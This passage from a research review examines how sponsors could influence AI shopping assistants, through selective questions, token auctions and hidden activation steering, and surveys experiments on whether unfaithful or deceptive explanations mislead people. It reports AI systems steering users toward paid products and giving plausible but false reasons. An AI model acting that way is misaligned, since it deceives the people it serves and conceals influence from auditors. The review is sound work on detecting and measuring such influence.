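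Shopping agents tend to avoid products marked "Sponsored", but *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Wadi and Ma that this reluctance weakens when the agent is told in its system prompt that it works for a booking platform.

### Influence through the questions an assistant asks

A sponsor can also influence a recommendation before the assistant makes it. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives an example with two pairs of headphones. Li doesn't name every feature, so call the first one sound quality:

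| | Price | Sound quality | Comfort | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones A | $103 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Headphones B | $114 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

The sponsor sells B. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" One shopper puts 68% of the weight on sound, 22% on comfort and 10% on battery life. Another has the weights for sound and comfort reversed. Both truthfully answer "comfort", and the assistant recommends B to both. Li's scale adds up the weighted scores and subtracts a little for the higher price. On that scale, B is the better choice for the second shopper, scoring 0.80 against 0.53 for A, but the worse choice for the first, scoring 0.53 against 0.76 for A.

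The explanation "We chose B because comfort matters more to you than battery life" would be factual, and it would probably describe the last step faithfully. It would still leave out the sponsor's influence, which was that the user was not asked about sound. The system that makes the final choice may have no information about the sponsor.

Li tested this in 40 cases with simulated shoppers. One language model wrote the questions, and a separate model call with no information about the sponsor chose the product. With neutral questions, it chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. The rate was the same when the question writer was told only that the platform would benefit from a certain product and to stay helpful. It rose to 70% when the question writer was told to leave out the rival's main strength. The change made 12 of the 40 simulated shoppers worse off and none better off.

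The experiment is small and artificial, and doesn't show that any real shop does this. The null result for the mild instruction is reassuring, though it comes from one model. But the experiment does show how a check of the final reason can miss a sponsor's influence. A language model that judged 20 of the manipulated conversations found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, including five that left the shopper noticeably worse off. The same judge caught the problem in all 20 when it assessed whether the assistant's question covered the important trade-off. A tester could also change which product is sponsored and see whether the assistant's questions change. Shoppers can reduce the risk by listing their priorities before the assistant asks anything.

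### Selling the words, or the model's internals

Qiu and Mei describe several proposals for selling influence over the text an AI system generates. In one, advertisers bid on each token, the small piece of text a language model writes at each step. In a simplified version where the advertisers are hotels, each hotel has its own preferred probabilities for the next word, and the system averages these probabilities, weighted by bid. If a hotel that bids $3 wants "quiet" to have a probability of 0.4, and one that bids $1 wants it to have 0.1, the result is (3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1) / 4 = 0.325. Advertisers can therefore pay to influence the stated reason as well as the recommendation. Qiu and Mei know of no publicly documented product that auctions sponsored content inside generated answers.

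A company could go further and change the model's internal activations. Activation steering adds a chosen pattern to them:

new activations = old activations + strength × pattern

If the pattern corresponds to a hotel chain, the model may become more likely to mention that chain. A company could in principle sell the strength setting to the chain. Wu and colleagues mention steering as a possible way to promote sponsors but didn't test it. They say it would take little compute to run but would require finding a pattern that represents the sponsor.

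A company could use activation steering to favor a sponsor without putting any instruction in the prompt that the model could quote or an auditor could find. The company could still measure the effect by turning the steering off and comparing the answers. Outsiders would need the company's cooperation, or at least its records of when it changed the steering.

### Advertising policies

The main assistants say they don't sell this kind of influence. Qiu and Mei compiled the companies' published policies as of May 2026:

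| Service | Paid advertising | Relation to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads for some users on the Free and Go plans | Below the answer, labeled and visually separate; OpenAI says ads don't influence answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads | Below the answer, with a line explaining the connection to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Search, shopping and app ads | Above or below the overview, and within it in some markets |
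| Meta AI | No paid placement in chats disclosed | Conversations may affect the ads people see on Meta's platforms |
| Perplexity | Product listings with direct purchase | Perplexity says advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | None | Anthropic says advertisers won't influence answers and rules out unsolicited product placements |

An outside audit by Lurie and colleagues, which Pouryousef and colleagues cite, also found that ChatGPT shows ads separately, below its answers. This separation is useful because people are bad at spotting ads inside the text. *Ads that Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an early study of chatbots that put ads in their answers, found that doing so reduced performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks. People are therefore unlikely to notice the ads through a drop in answer quality.

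The reason given for showing an ad can also be incomplete. OpenAI describes an auction based on both the advertiser's bid and the ad's relevance to the conversation. In a simple version that multiplies the two, a hotel that bids $2 with a relevance of 0.5 scores 1.0 and beats one that bids $1 with a relevance of 0.8. The explanation "You're seeing this because you asked about hotels in Rome" would be true of both hotels, but it wouldn't mention the higher bid that made the less relevant one win.

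It is harder to check whether ads influence answers than to check where the ads appear on the screen. If answers that recommend a brand often appear with that brand's ads, the system may have matched the ad to the conversation. An advertiser could run a better test by switching its campaign on and off on randomly chosen days and asking the same questions many times each day. If the answers recommended its products more often on days with ads, the ads and answers would not be properly separated.

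Even an assistant that sells no ads can pass on a paid recommendation. AI agents often use outside tools, such as a shop's search function, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Pouryousef and colleagues checked 101,363 open servers that offer such tools and found evidence of advertising on only 579 (0.57%). But of the 6,499 ads they collected, just 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for showing the ad. An assistant that receives an unlabeled ad may recommend the product on its merits without any sign that someone paid to list it. The researchers propose that tools attach a standard label to every paid item, which the user's software could display regardless of what the assistant writes.

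## Measuring whether unfaithful reasons mislead people more than no reasons

When assistants argued for sponsored books instead of only listing them first, the share of customers who chose one rose from 26.8% to 61.2%. But that comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the unfaithful reasons. That requires an experiment that changes only the reason.

### One recommendation, four versions of the reason

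Suppose a shopper wants a laptop that is light, lasts all day and costs less than $900. From a list of five, an assistant picks laptop C because it has an "Overall Pick" badge. Laptop D is lighter, lasts longer and costs less, so C is a bad recommendation for this shopper. Researchers could show the same recommendation to four randomly formed groups:

| Group | What the shopper reads |
|---|---|
| No reason | "We recommend laptop C." |
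| Faithful reason | "We recommend laptop C because it has the Overall Pick badge." |
| Plausible but unfaithful reason | "We recommend laptop C because it is light enough for travel." |
| Placebo | "We recommend laptop C because our system selected it." |

Comparing the unfaithful reason with no reason tests whether unfaithful reasons mislead people more. The placebo condition shows whether any sentence containing "because" would have had the same effect. The faithful-reason condition shows whether the harm comes from misnaming the cause or from giving a reason at all.

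The unfaithful sentence has to be true of the laptop, or the experiment would test the effect of factual errors instead. The researchers also have to know what caused the recommendation. They can introduce the cause themselves, as with the badge, or measure it, for example with leave-one-out influence in a conventional recommender.

Shoppers can't see what drove a recommendation, so they can react only to the words. If one assistant ranks by weight and another by badges, and both recommend laptop C "because it is light", their customers will behave the same way. Unfaithful reasons lead to worse choices only if they are more persuasive than the reasons an honest system would give, or if they describe as "light" laptops that a system ranking by weight would not have recommended. A fair test therefore needs many recommendations and several wordings of each kind of reason. An experiment with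 a single pair of sentences might show only that lightness is a better selling point than a badge.

The main score is the wrong-acceptance rate, the share of bad recommendations that people accept. The experiment also needs some good recommendations, because a shopper can get a perfect wrong-acceptance rate by rejecting everything. Choice quality covers both accepting bad recommendations and rejecting good ones. If laptop D scores 80 points on the shopper's own priorities and laptop C scores 65, buying C lowers choice quality by 15 points.

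Trust ratings are easier to collect than data on what people do, but they are a poor substitute for it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.425 between people's ratings of their trust in an AI system and how often they followed its advice. The ratings therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

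A reason that raises trust could also improve or worsen people's decisions, depending on whether the advice is correct. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors made diagnoses with a simulated AI assistant. When they reported high trust, they switched to 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When they reported low trust, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when trust was higher.

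### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose people accept 30% of bad recommendations without a reason and 40% with an unfaithful one. The standard formula for the number of people per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm risk at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01 ≈ 353, and slight variants of the formula give up to 356. The experiment therefore needs about 355 people per group, or 1,420 in all, if each person judges one bad recommendation.

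Comparing the unfaithful reason with each of the other three groups requires a stricter threshold, which raises the number to about 470 people per group. Detecting a 5-point difference, from 30% to 35%, takes nearly 1,400 per group. With 25 people per group, the experiment would detect the 10-point difference only about one time in nine.

Having each person judge several recommendations reduces the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because some people accept almost everything. If each person judges four bad recommendations and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, the number of judgments must be multiplied by 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. Each group then needs 568 judgments, or 142 people.

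### Experiments with books, meals and films

In an early study by Bilgic and Mooney (2005), people rated books after seeing only an explanation of why each was recommended, then rated them again after learning more about them. When the explanation showed how similar readers had rated a book, people's first ratings were on average 0.74 points higher than their second. The similar readers' ratings were real, and showing them would be a faithful reason in a system that ranks books by such ratings. A faithful reason can therefore mislead people about whether they will like something.

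Research on placebo explanations goes back to an experiment by Langer and colleagues in which someone asked to go first at a library copier. When the favor was small, 60% of people agreed if the asker gave no reason, 94% if the asker said they were in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies".

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried this with a meal-planning app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose the salad, compared with four of the ten who saw a placebo explanation and four of the ten who saw a "real" one. Trust ratings were similar in the two groups with explanations, and generally higher than in the group without.

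A difference of four between two groups of ten would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The placebo also gave people a reason to follow the recommendation, telling them they would get the best result with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. All four people who chose the salad in that group said they wanted the best result for the mother. The "real" explanation was invented, because the app was a mock-up with no algorithm behind it. Eiband and colleagues in effect compared no reason, a vague claim of quality and a plausible invented reason.

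*Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, a later study by Ooge, Kato and Verbert, used a working recommender that suggested mathematics exercises to 37 pupils aged 13 to 18. The real explanation was a statement that the exercise matched the pupil's level, along with the number of attempts similar pupils had needed. It was fairly faithful, since the algorithm used both. The placebo was only a statement that the algorithm had calculated the recommendation.

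The placebo explanation didn't raise trust, and some pupils noticed that it was empty. But pupils who saw it accepted more recommendations than those who saw no explanation (p = 0.039 in a one-sided test), an effect that measuring trust alone would have missed. Each group had only about a dozen pupils, so the result needs to be replicated. It also isn't known whether the extra exercises pupils accepted were bad choices.

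Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, came closer to measuring bad choices. They asked 129 people which films they had seen and liked, and used three collaborative filters to rank the films each person hadn't seen. Each person chose between three films, one from each third of the ranking. The reasons combined short positive and negative points from real customer reviews. A balanced reason had two of each, and a one-sided reason had three or four of one kind.

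| Reasons shown | Chose top film | Chose middle film | Chose bottom film |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Balanced for all three films | 40% | 28% | 32% |
| Mostly praise for the bottom film | 36% | 27% | 38% |
| Mostly criticism of the top film | 37% | 34% | 29% |

Praise raised the bottom film's share by 12 percentage points compared with no reasons, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. Balanced reasons also made the ranking less distinct, but this effect was small enough to be due to chance. Balog and colleagues suggest that mentioning both good and bad points may encourage people to take a risk on a film.

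These texts described the films and weren't presented as the system's reasons for picking them. The results therefore show that one-sided facts can change people's choices, but they don't show that misstating the reasons for a recommendation does. The bottom-ranked film is also only a rough stand-in for a bad choice. Without any reasons, people chose the top film 43% of the time, so the ranking was a weak guide to what they wanted.

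The largest of these recommendation studies found some evidence that a reason can also put people off. In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026) asked 759 people how willing they were to watch recommended films, on a scale of 1 to 7. The average was 4.61 with no explanation, 4.36 with a generic one, and 4.85 with one that mentioned films the person had seen. In an analysis that accounted for each person giving several ratings, the drop with generic explanations was no longer significant, but the gain from mentioning films the person had seen was still significant.

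Feng and colleagues prompted the language model to highlight how each film fit the viewing history, but they didn't test whether those links had driven the recommendation. If some hadn't, the study suggests that unfaithful reasons attract people more than no reasons do. It doesn't show that people were misled, because nobody watched the films.

### Experiments where the AI is sometimes wrong

A film has no correct answer, so most researchers who want to measure wrong acceptance use questions that do. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, judged whether each was correct, and earned 25 cents for every accurate judgment. There were five groups of about 25 people:

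| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The wrong-acceptance rate also follows from two other figures in the paper, the accuracy of people's judgments and the share of right answers they accepted (recall). Because half the answers were wrong:

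wrong acceptance = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

For the group that saw only the answer, this gives 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538 = 53.3%. It gives about 58% for the one-sided argument and 47% for the arguments on both sides. These figures differ slightly from the table's, probably because the paper's calculations cover slightly different numbers of people.

By wrong acceptance, the one-sided argument did the most harm. But Palod and colleagues' main measure, "false trust", is highest when people saw no explanation. It is the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

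false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by only 4. People therefore accepted more wrong answers, but these made up a smaller share of all the answers they accepted.

Wrong acceptance measures how likely users are to accept a bad recommendation, which matters most when a single mistake could do serious harm. False trust measures how often the recommendations users accept turn out to be wrong, but it depends heavily on the system's error rate. If only a tenth of the answers had been wrong and people had still accepted right and wrong answers at the observed rates, false trust would have been 9.1% with no explanation and 8.0% with the one-sided argument.

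Some of the paper's claims don't match its figures. It says that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with no explanation, but in the figures all four kinds of explanation reduced it. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the answer-only group had the highest false trust, and attributes this to participants' limited knowledge. It also says that only the arguments for and against helped people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but the summary did both too, and the full reasoning did so by a tiny margin.

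The groups are also too small to settle the question. The 4-point rise in wrong acceptance with the one-sided argument has a margin of error of about 14 points, even if every judgment is independent. The 11-point difference between the one-sided and two-sided arguments could also be due to chance.

Other studies haven't found a large effect on wrong acceptance either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Given the 95% interval, explanations could have raised wrong acceptance by up to about 8 points or lowered it by up to about 4. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), neutral and mildly persuasive explanations made people follow AI predictions more often, but accuracy didn't change significantly. Extremely persuasive ones seemed to work less well, perhaps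 because people found them unconvincing.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested a form of unfaithful reason by giving some participants explanations written for a different case. Participants judged how large a model's error was. Their accuracy was 45.0% with no explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the one from another case. On this task, the mismatched explanation was about as good as the right one, and neither clearly improved accuracy. Confidence rose a little with both, though the increase was only borderline significant for the mismatched explanation. Every group also saw numerical data about the model's prediction, which may have limited the effect of the explanations.

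### When an explanation changes someone's mind

Accepting a wrong answer is worse if the person would otherwise have got it right. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, measured how often this happens by asking for people's own judgment first. Their 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI suggestion, and then made a final choice. When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if their first answer was wrong and 34% of the time if it was right.

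These rates cover only cases where the person and the AI disagreed, so they aren't comparable with Palod and colleagues' figures, which cover every wrong answer. Palod and colleagues' figures also count people who already believed a wrong answer before the AI gave it.

Written explanations had the strongest effect on people with no experience of AI, who switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time and to the right answer 76.7% of the time. The explanations persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad. People with experience of AI switched to the wrong answer 36.9% of the time and to the right answer 51.1% of the time. These subgroup results are descriptive, and Spillner and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing the data.

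Their study included both invented and fairly faithful explanations. In the first round, the researchers decided the AI's suggestions in advance, then highlighted data that fitted them. In the second round, a real model made the suggestions, and the explanations came from SHAP. The written explanations that misled novices so often came from the second round, so being fairly faithful evidently didn't stop them from misleading people. But comparing the two rounds can't show whether invented reasons are worse, because the format of the explanations changed too.

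The clearest evidence that a deceptive reason misleads people more than a wrong verdict alone comes from a study of news headlines. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate the truth of headlines or trivia statements from 1 to 5, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Half saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and the rest also saw a reason. For false headlines, a wrong verdict alone raised belief by 0.71 points, and a deceptive reason raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a deceptive reason lowered it by another 0.72.

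People who did well on a test of reflective thinking weren't significantly better protected, but people believed false headlines less when the reason didn't logically support the verdict. Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive reasons changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. That comparison is less convincing, because someone who rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move only one point up but three points down.

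This experiment tested false verdicts backed by misleading arguments, not explanations that misstate what caused a verdict. The researchers had GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is FALSE because...", so the prompt determined the verdict before the model wrote any reason. Even the honest explanations were therefore post-hoc and didn't name what had produced the verdict. Labeling explanations as honest or deceptive is also difficult. One trivia example in the paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. The effects given here are for headlines, so this error doesn't affect them.

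Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, came closest to using all four kinds of reason. They showed 99 participants headlines suggested by a language model, with either no reason, a remark that the model had thought carefully, an ordinary explanation, or an explanation the model had deliberately made false. When participants rated the responses one at a time, the kind of reason made no significant difference to trust. When they ranked responses side by side, they put the false explanations below the ordinary ones but above the remark about careful thought.

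Shoppers usually see one reason at a time, so the individual ratings are closer to real use. But Sharma and colleagues measured only opinions. No headline was objectively bad, so participants could not wrongly accept one. Sharma and colleagues also assumed, without testing, that the ordinary explanations were faithful.

All of these studies lack something that the four-group experiment needs:

| Study | Faithful reason | Plausible but unfaithful reason | Placebo | Main outcome |
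|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiband and colleagues | No | Yes, for a mock-up | Yes, but with a claim of quality | Trust, one meal choice |
| Ooge and colleagues | Mostly | No | Yes | Trust, acceptance |
| Balog and colleagues | No | One-sided facts, no claim about the cause | No | Film choice |
| Feng and colleagues | Not checked | Not checked | No | Ratings |
| Palod and colleagues | Not checked | Arguments by another model | No | Wrong acceptance |
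| Spillner and colleagues | Mostly | Yes, in a different format | No | Changes of mind |
| Danry and colleagues | No | Yes, with misleading content | No | Belief |
| Sharma and colleagues | Not checked | Yes | Nearly | Trust |
| *Quality Without Usefulness* | Not checked | Text from another case | The same text | Accuracy, confidence |

Every study in the table had a group that saw no reason. The studies most often lacked a group that saw a faithful reason, tested against what actually drove the recommendation.

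### Bad choices, false beliefs and unnoticed bias

An unfaithful reason can lead people to accept a bad recommendation, give them a false belief about how the system works, or stop them from noticing that the system is biased. These harms can occur separately. Someone told that a film suits their love of spy stories may enjoy the film but still misunderstand why the system recommended it.

Researchers have measured how often people accept bad advice better than they have measured other harms, but mostly with exam questions and predictions rather than products. The evidence suggests that a persuasive reason can mislead people more than a verdict with no reason, as with the false headlines, but the effect on how often they accept wrong advice is often small or uncertain. The effect may be larger for products, because shoppers have less to check a recommendation against.

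There is less evidence about false beliefs. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) changed the text of a model's written reasoning to measure which steps influenced later ones, then asked people which step had influenced a given later step. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where most people agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time.

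In Palod and colleagues' study, people found the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They said it helped in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But the answers came from DeepSeek-R1, and a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the argument after seeing only the answer.

Neither result compares an unfaithful reason with no reason. Hong and Roth's small study did compare explanations with no explanations, and found that explanations made people much more confident in their predictions of GPT-4's answers but barely more accurate.

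People who get no explanation can also form false beliefs. In the exercise study, one pupil who saw no explanation wrongly decided that the recommendations depended on how good the pupils had said they were at mathematics. Two others thought they had received an explanation. In a proper test, researchers would ask people in all four groups what would change the recommendation. For *The Bourne Identity*, they could ask whether telling the service "no more spies" would get rid of such films, and count the people who were confident and wrong. In a longer test, they could ask people to make the films disappear and count how many attempts they needed.

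None of these studies has measured whether unfaithful reasons hide bias better than giving no reasons. Salvi and colleagues asked book buyers whether the assistant had been biased, but the assistants that argued for sponsored books also promoted them more strongly, so there was more bias to notice.

The study of dropout predictions suggests that people may not read reasons closely enough to notice a problem. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the explanations, and 87% of participants didn't follow it. Some may have read the instruction and ignored it because it told them to make a mistake. The case was also the easiest in the study, and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Across all cases, people spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. A recruiter who shares a hiring tool's bias would therefore have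 little reason to look closely at its explanations.

Testing this would require a series of decisions, because a bias usually shows up only across many cases. Recruiters could review 40 hiring recommendations, some from a tool that favors men and some from one that doesn't, and then say which tool was biased. Without the fair tool, a recruiter who suspects everything would score perfectly.

It isn't obvious which group would do better. Forty sensible-sounding reasons could make each decision look fine and distract the recruiters from the pattern. But reasons also give careful readers something to compare. In the loan study by Arcuschin and colleagues, the model's reasoning was inconsistent about how much the same debt ratio mattered. Someone who saw only "approved" and "rejected" could notice that the outcomes differed, but would have no stated reasons to check for inconsistencies.

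## Choosing which reasons to show

Nobody has yet tested which kind of reason misleads people least, but anyone who runs a recommender or an assistant still has to decide what to show with each recommendation. In the earlier example, a hotel site ranks hotels by location, guest reviews and commission, and its top hotel, here called the Bristol, would come fourth without its extra commission. A guest who likes quiet hotels reads, "We recommend the Bristol because it is quiet." The Bristol is quiet, but the ranker has no data on noise.

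The site has at least six alternatives:

| Option | What the guest reads |
|---|---|
| No reason | "We recommend the Bristol." |
| Plain description | "The Bristol is a quiet hotel in the old town." |
| Reason compiled from recorded drivers | "The Bristol comes first because of its location, its guest reviews and the commission it pays us." |
| The model's own rationale | "You mentioned that you sleep badly in noisy places, so I chose the Bristol." |
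| Arguments for and against | "For: quiet and central. Against: small rooms, no elevator, $30 a night more than similar hotels." |
| Disclosure of omitted drivers | "The Bristol is central and well reviewed. It also pays us extra commission, and would come fourth otherwise." |

Giving no reason takes no work and can't misstate what drove the recommendation. But it doesn't help the guest decide or show them how to correct the system, and it leaves the commission hidden. This option suits low-stakes choices that people can judge for themselves, such as the next song in a playlist.

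A plain description of a hotel helps a guest decide, and a booking site can write one without knowing how its ranking system works. But the guest may mistake the description for the reason the hotel was recommended, especially if the site tells only guests who like quiet that the hotel is quiet. Placing the text under "About this hotel" instead of "Recommended for you" might reduce that risk. The description also has to be balanced, since a one-sided selection of facts can change what people choose.

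When the reasons shown for a hotel ranking come from a record of what drove it, guests can see what would change the ranking. Producing these reasons requires recording what the ranker used and measuring how much each factor mattered, which is easier for a conventional ranker than for a language model. The reasons can also be dull or embarrassing, and hotels may use them to game the ranking.

Asking a language model for a rationale is the easiest way to get a fluent, personal reason. If the model made the choice, its rationale may be partly right, but the operator can't know how often without running tests like those described earlier. If a separate ranker made the choice, the model's rationale is a guess. The rationale in the table is more personal than the original sentence but no more faithful. The site could label it as AI-generated, but Maes and colleagues report that such labels consistently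 reduce trust. Less trust may be appropriate for an untested reason, but the label would also make people doubt a correct one.

Showing arguments for and against a recommendation gives people claims to check and a reason to hesitate. People who saw both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw a one-sided argument, though the difference could be due to chance. But these arguments don't reveal what drove the recommendation, and a seller can pick harmless drawbacks to show.

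Disclosing an omitted driver matters most when the guest would object to it. The site must also remove the false claim, because "We recommend the Bristol because it is quiet (we earn a commission)" still gives the wrong cause. "Sponsored" labels had at most a modest effect on book buyers. Adding that the hotel would otherwise rank fourth gives the guest much more information than a label does, but whether this changes more decisions is untested. For assistants, Maes and colleagues suggest letting users see the prompt, which would reveal a sponsor's instruction, though probably few people would read it.

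The options can be combined. For a service that can't measure the other drivers of a recommendation, a plain description plus a disclosure of any commercial driver seems a sensible default, because the service can support everything it says.

### Honest reasons can score badly

A company that picks the explanation with the best ratings may end up with one that doesn't match what drove the recommendation. In *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, Oshchepkov and Tommasel compared fixed templates with explanations written by language models for three music and film recommenders. One recommender ranked items only by popularity, so every user got much the same list. Its template gave the full reason by stating that the item was popular.

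GPT-4.1-mini, one of the language models that wrote the texts, also rated them and the templates from 1 to 5 on persuasiveness, transparency, satisfaction and accuracy. The popularity templates averaged 1.93 for music and 2.34 for films. The model's own texts averaged 4.03 to 4.18 when it had the user's profile and history, almost as high as its texts for the personalized recommenders. On transparency, the music templates scored 1.01, while the texts that drew on the user's history scored 3.40 to 3.71.

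The judge was given the user's profile, the item and the text, which isn't enough to check how the recommender worked. It seems to have given higher scores to any text that connected the item to the user's tastes, although those tastes had no effect on the popularity ranking. Oshchepkov and Tommasel warn that such texts could persuade people with reasons that don't reflect the recommendation. The judge may also have scored its own writing higher, but the texts it wrote without the user's profile and history averaged only 2.53 and 3.05, so that probably explains only part of the gap. No people rated the texts, so the scores don't show what users would think. But many developers now use language models as judges, and this one's scores would have discouraged them from choosing the honest sentence.

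### Building the sentence from measured influence

Several research teams have designed systems to produce faithful reasons. In FIRE, the system by Sani and colleagues described earlier, SHAP divides a classifier's prediction among features such as how often a guest's reviews mention exercise and how often a hotel's reviews mention the gym:

prediction = average prediction + Σ contributions of the features

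A language model receives the names of the most influential features, the predicted sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and the required structure. It then writes 20 to 30 words using at most five of the features.

FIRE picks features by the size of their SHAP contribution, ignoring its direction. This guarantees that the listed features influenced the classifier's output, in SHAP's sense of influence, but the sentence written from them can still describe that influence incorrectly. Suppose the average prediction is 0.2, the gym adds 0.5, the guest's interest in exercise adds 0.3 and the noise level subtracts 0.4, for a total of 0.6. Noise has the second-largest contribution, so it goes on the list. Unless the prompt also gives the direction, a model told to explain a positive prediction could write that the hotel has "pleasant noise levels".

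Explanations can also go wrong when they link a hotel's features to a guest's preferences. "You'll enjoy the gym because exercise matters to you" implies that the gym counted for more because this guest cares about exercise. SHAP scores each feature's contribution separately, and the language model is prompted to supply the link. Sani and colleagues show cases where the link makes no sense, such as an explanation that an attentive concierge and spacious bathrooms match a guest's wish for convenient dining.

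FIRE's predictions were about as accurate as those of its rivals. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.73 for hotels, 0.72 for films and 0.65 for restaurants, compared with 0.74, 0.72 and 0.63 for the best of the others. Its explanations did well on variety, structure and matching the tone of the predicted rating, but the prompt specifies the structure and includes the predicted sentiment.

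The most informative test compared each explanation with the review that the user wrote. For hotels, FIRE's explanations mentioned the need expressed in the review 56% of the time and the relevant hotel feature 24% of the time. The figures for PRAG, a system that draws on old reviews, were 46% and 22%. For restaurants, PRAG tied with FIRE on needs and did better on features (29% against 26%), although the paper says that FIRE beat every other system.

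All of these tests measure consistency. The comparison with reviews is an odd choice for a paper that criticizes other researchers for treating reviews as explanations. In a causal test, the researchers would change the features named in the sentence, rerun the classifier and check whether the prediction moved more than when they changed other features. That would be easy, since the classifier is small and fast. They would also need to compare hotels, because FIRE explains why a guest should like one hotel but not why that hotel ranked above the next.

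### Writing the reason before the item

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration*, trained small Gemma 3 models to write a reason first and then name the product they recommend. To create the training examples, they showed GPT-4o Amazon customers' purchase histories, each with the product the customer bought next, and had it explain why that product fitted. They dropped the explanations that GPT-4o flagged as incoherent.

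GPT-4o was given the product the customer bought, but no information about why they bought it. The training reasons are therefore post-hoc, even though the finished system writes its reasons before it recommends a product. The trained model learns to write text that sounds like a good justification, and nothing in the method forces its recommendation to depend on the content of that text.

The system was slightly better than its rivals at putting the right grocery product first (6.83% of the time against 6.57%) and clearly better for office products (5.14% against 3.15%). The paper's abstract names fashion and scientific products instead, which doesn't match the data it describes. ChatGPT rated how good the reasons looked and gave the top score to 75.71% of the system's reasons, about 4 percentage points more than for a model twelve times as large.

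The trained model recommended more accurately when it wrote a reason first than when it named the item directly, so the extra text had some effect on the choice. But any relevant text might have had the same effect. A better test would be to change "prefers low-sugar snacks" to "prefers spicy snacks" in the written reason and check whether the recommended snack changes too.

Park and colleagues also tested the system on real customers for eight weeks in July and August 2025. People clicked on its recommendations 1.48 times as often as on those picked by staff and 1.61 times as often as on those from conventional models. The other recommendations came without reasons, so the test can't show how much of the difference came from the choice of product and how much from the text. More clicks also wouldn't show that the reasons were true.

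### Making the recommender work from its reasons

*Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales* (Hou, Wang and Kang, 2026) presents PROVE-REC, the system that comes closest to building faithfulness into its design. In the first of two passes, a language model reads up to 20 of a user's past purchases, with ratings and reviews for the latest three, and writes short claims that cite those purchases. For example, it might write "prefers comfort", citing a five-star review of some headphones, and "avoids short battery life", citing a two-star review of some earbuds. In the second pass, the model sees only the claims and the cited purchases, and recommends the next item.

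Hou and colleagues call the claims and citations a "preference proof", though it is not a mathematical proof. It helps users mainly because they can check it. A customer who reads "you prefer comfort, based on your headphone review" can look up the review and object. The automatic checks on the training examples confirmed that each cited purchase existed, but not that the review supported the claim.

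With two passes, the second pass can't read purchases that the proof leaves out. Those purchases can still affect the result, because the model reads the full history in the first pass before it decides what to claim. A headset that the proof never cites could have prompted the claim about comfort. The second pass can also rely on what the model learned in training, such as which products are popular.

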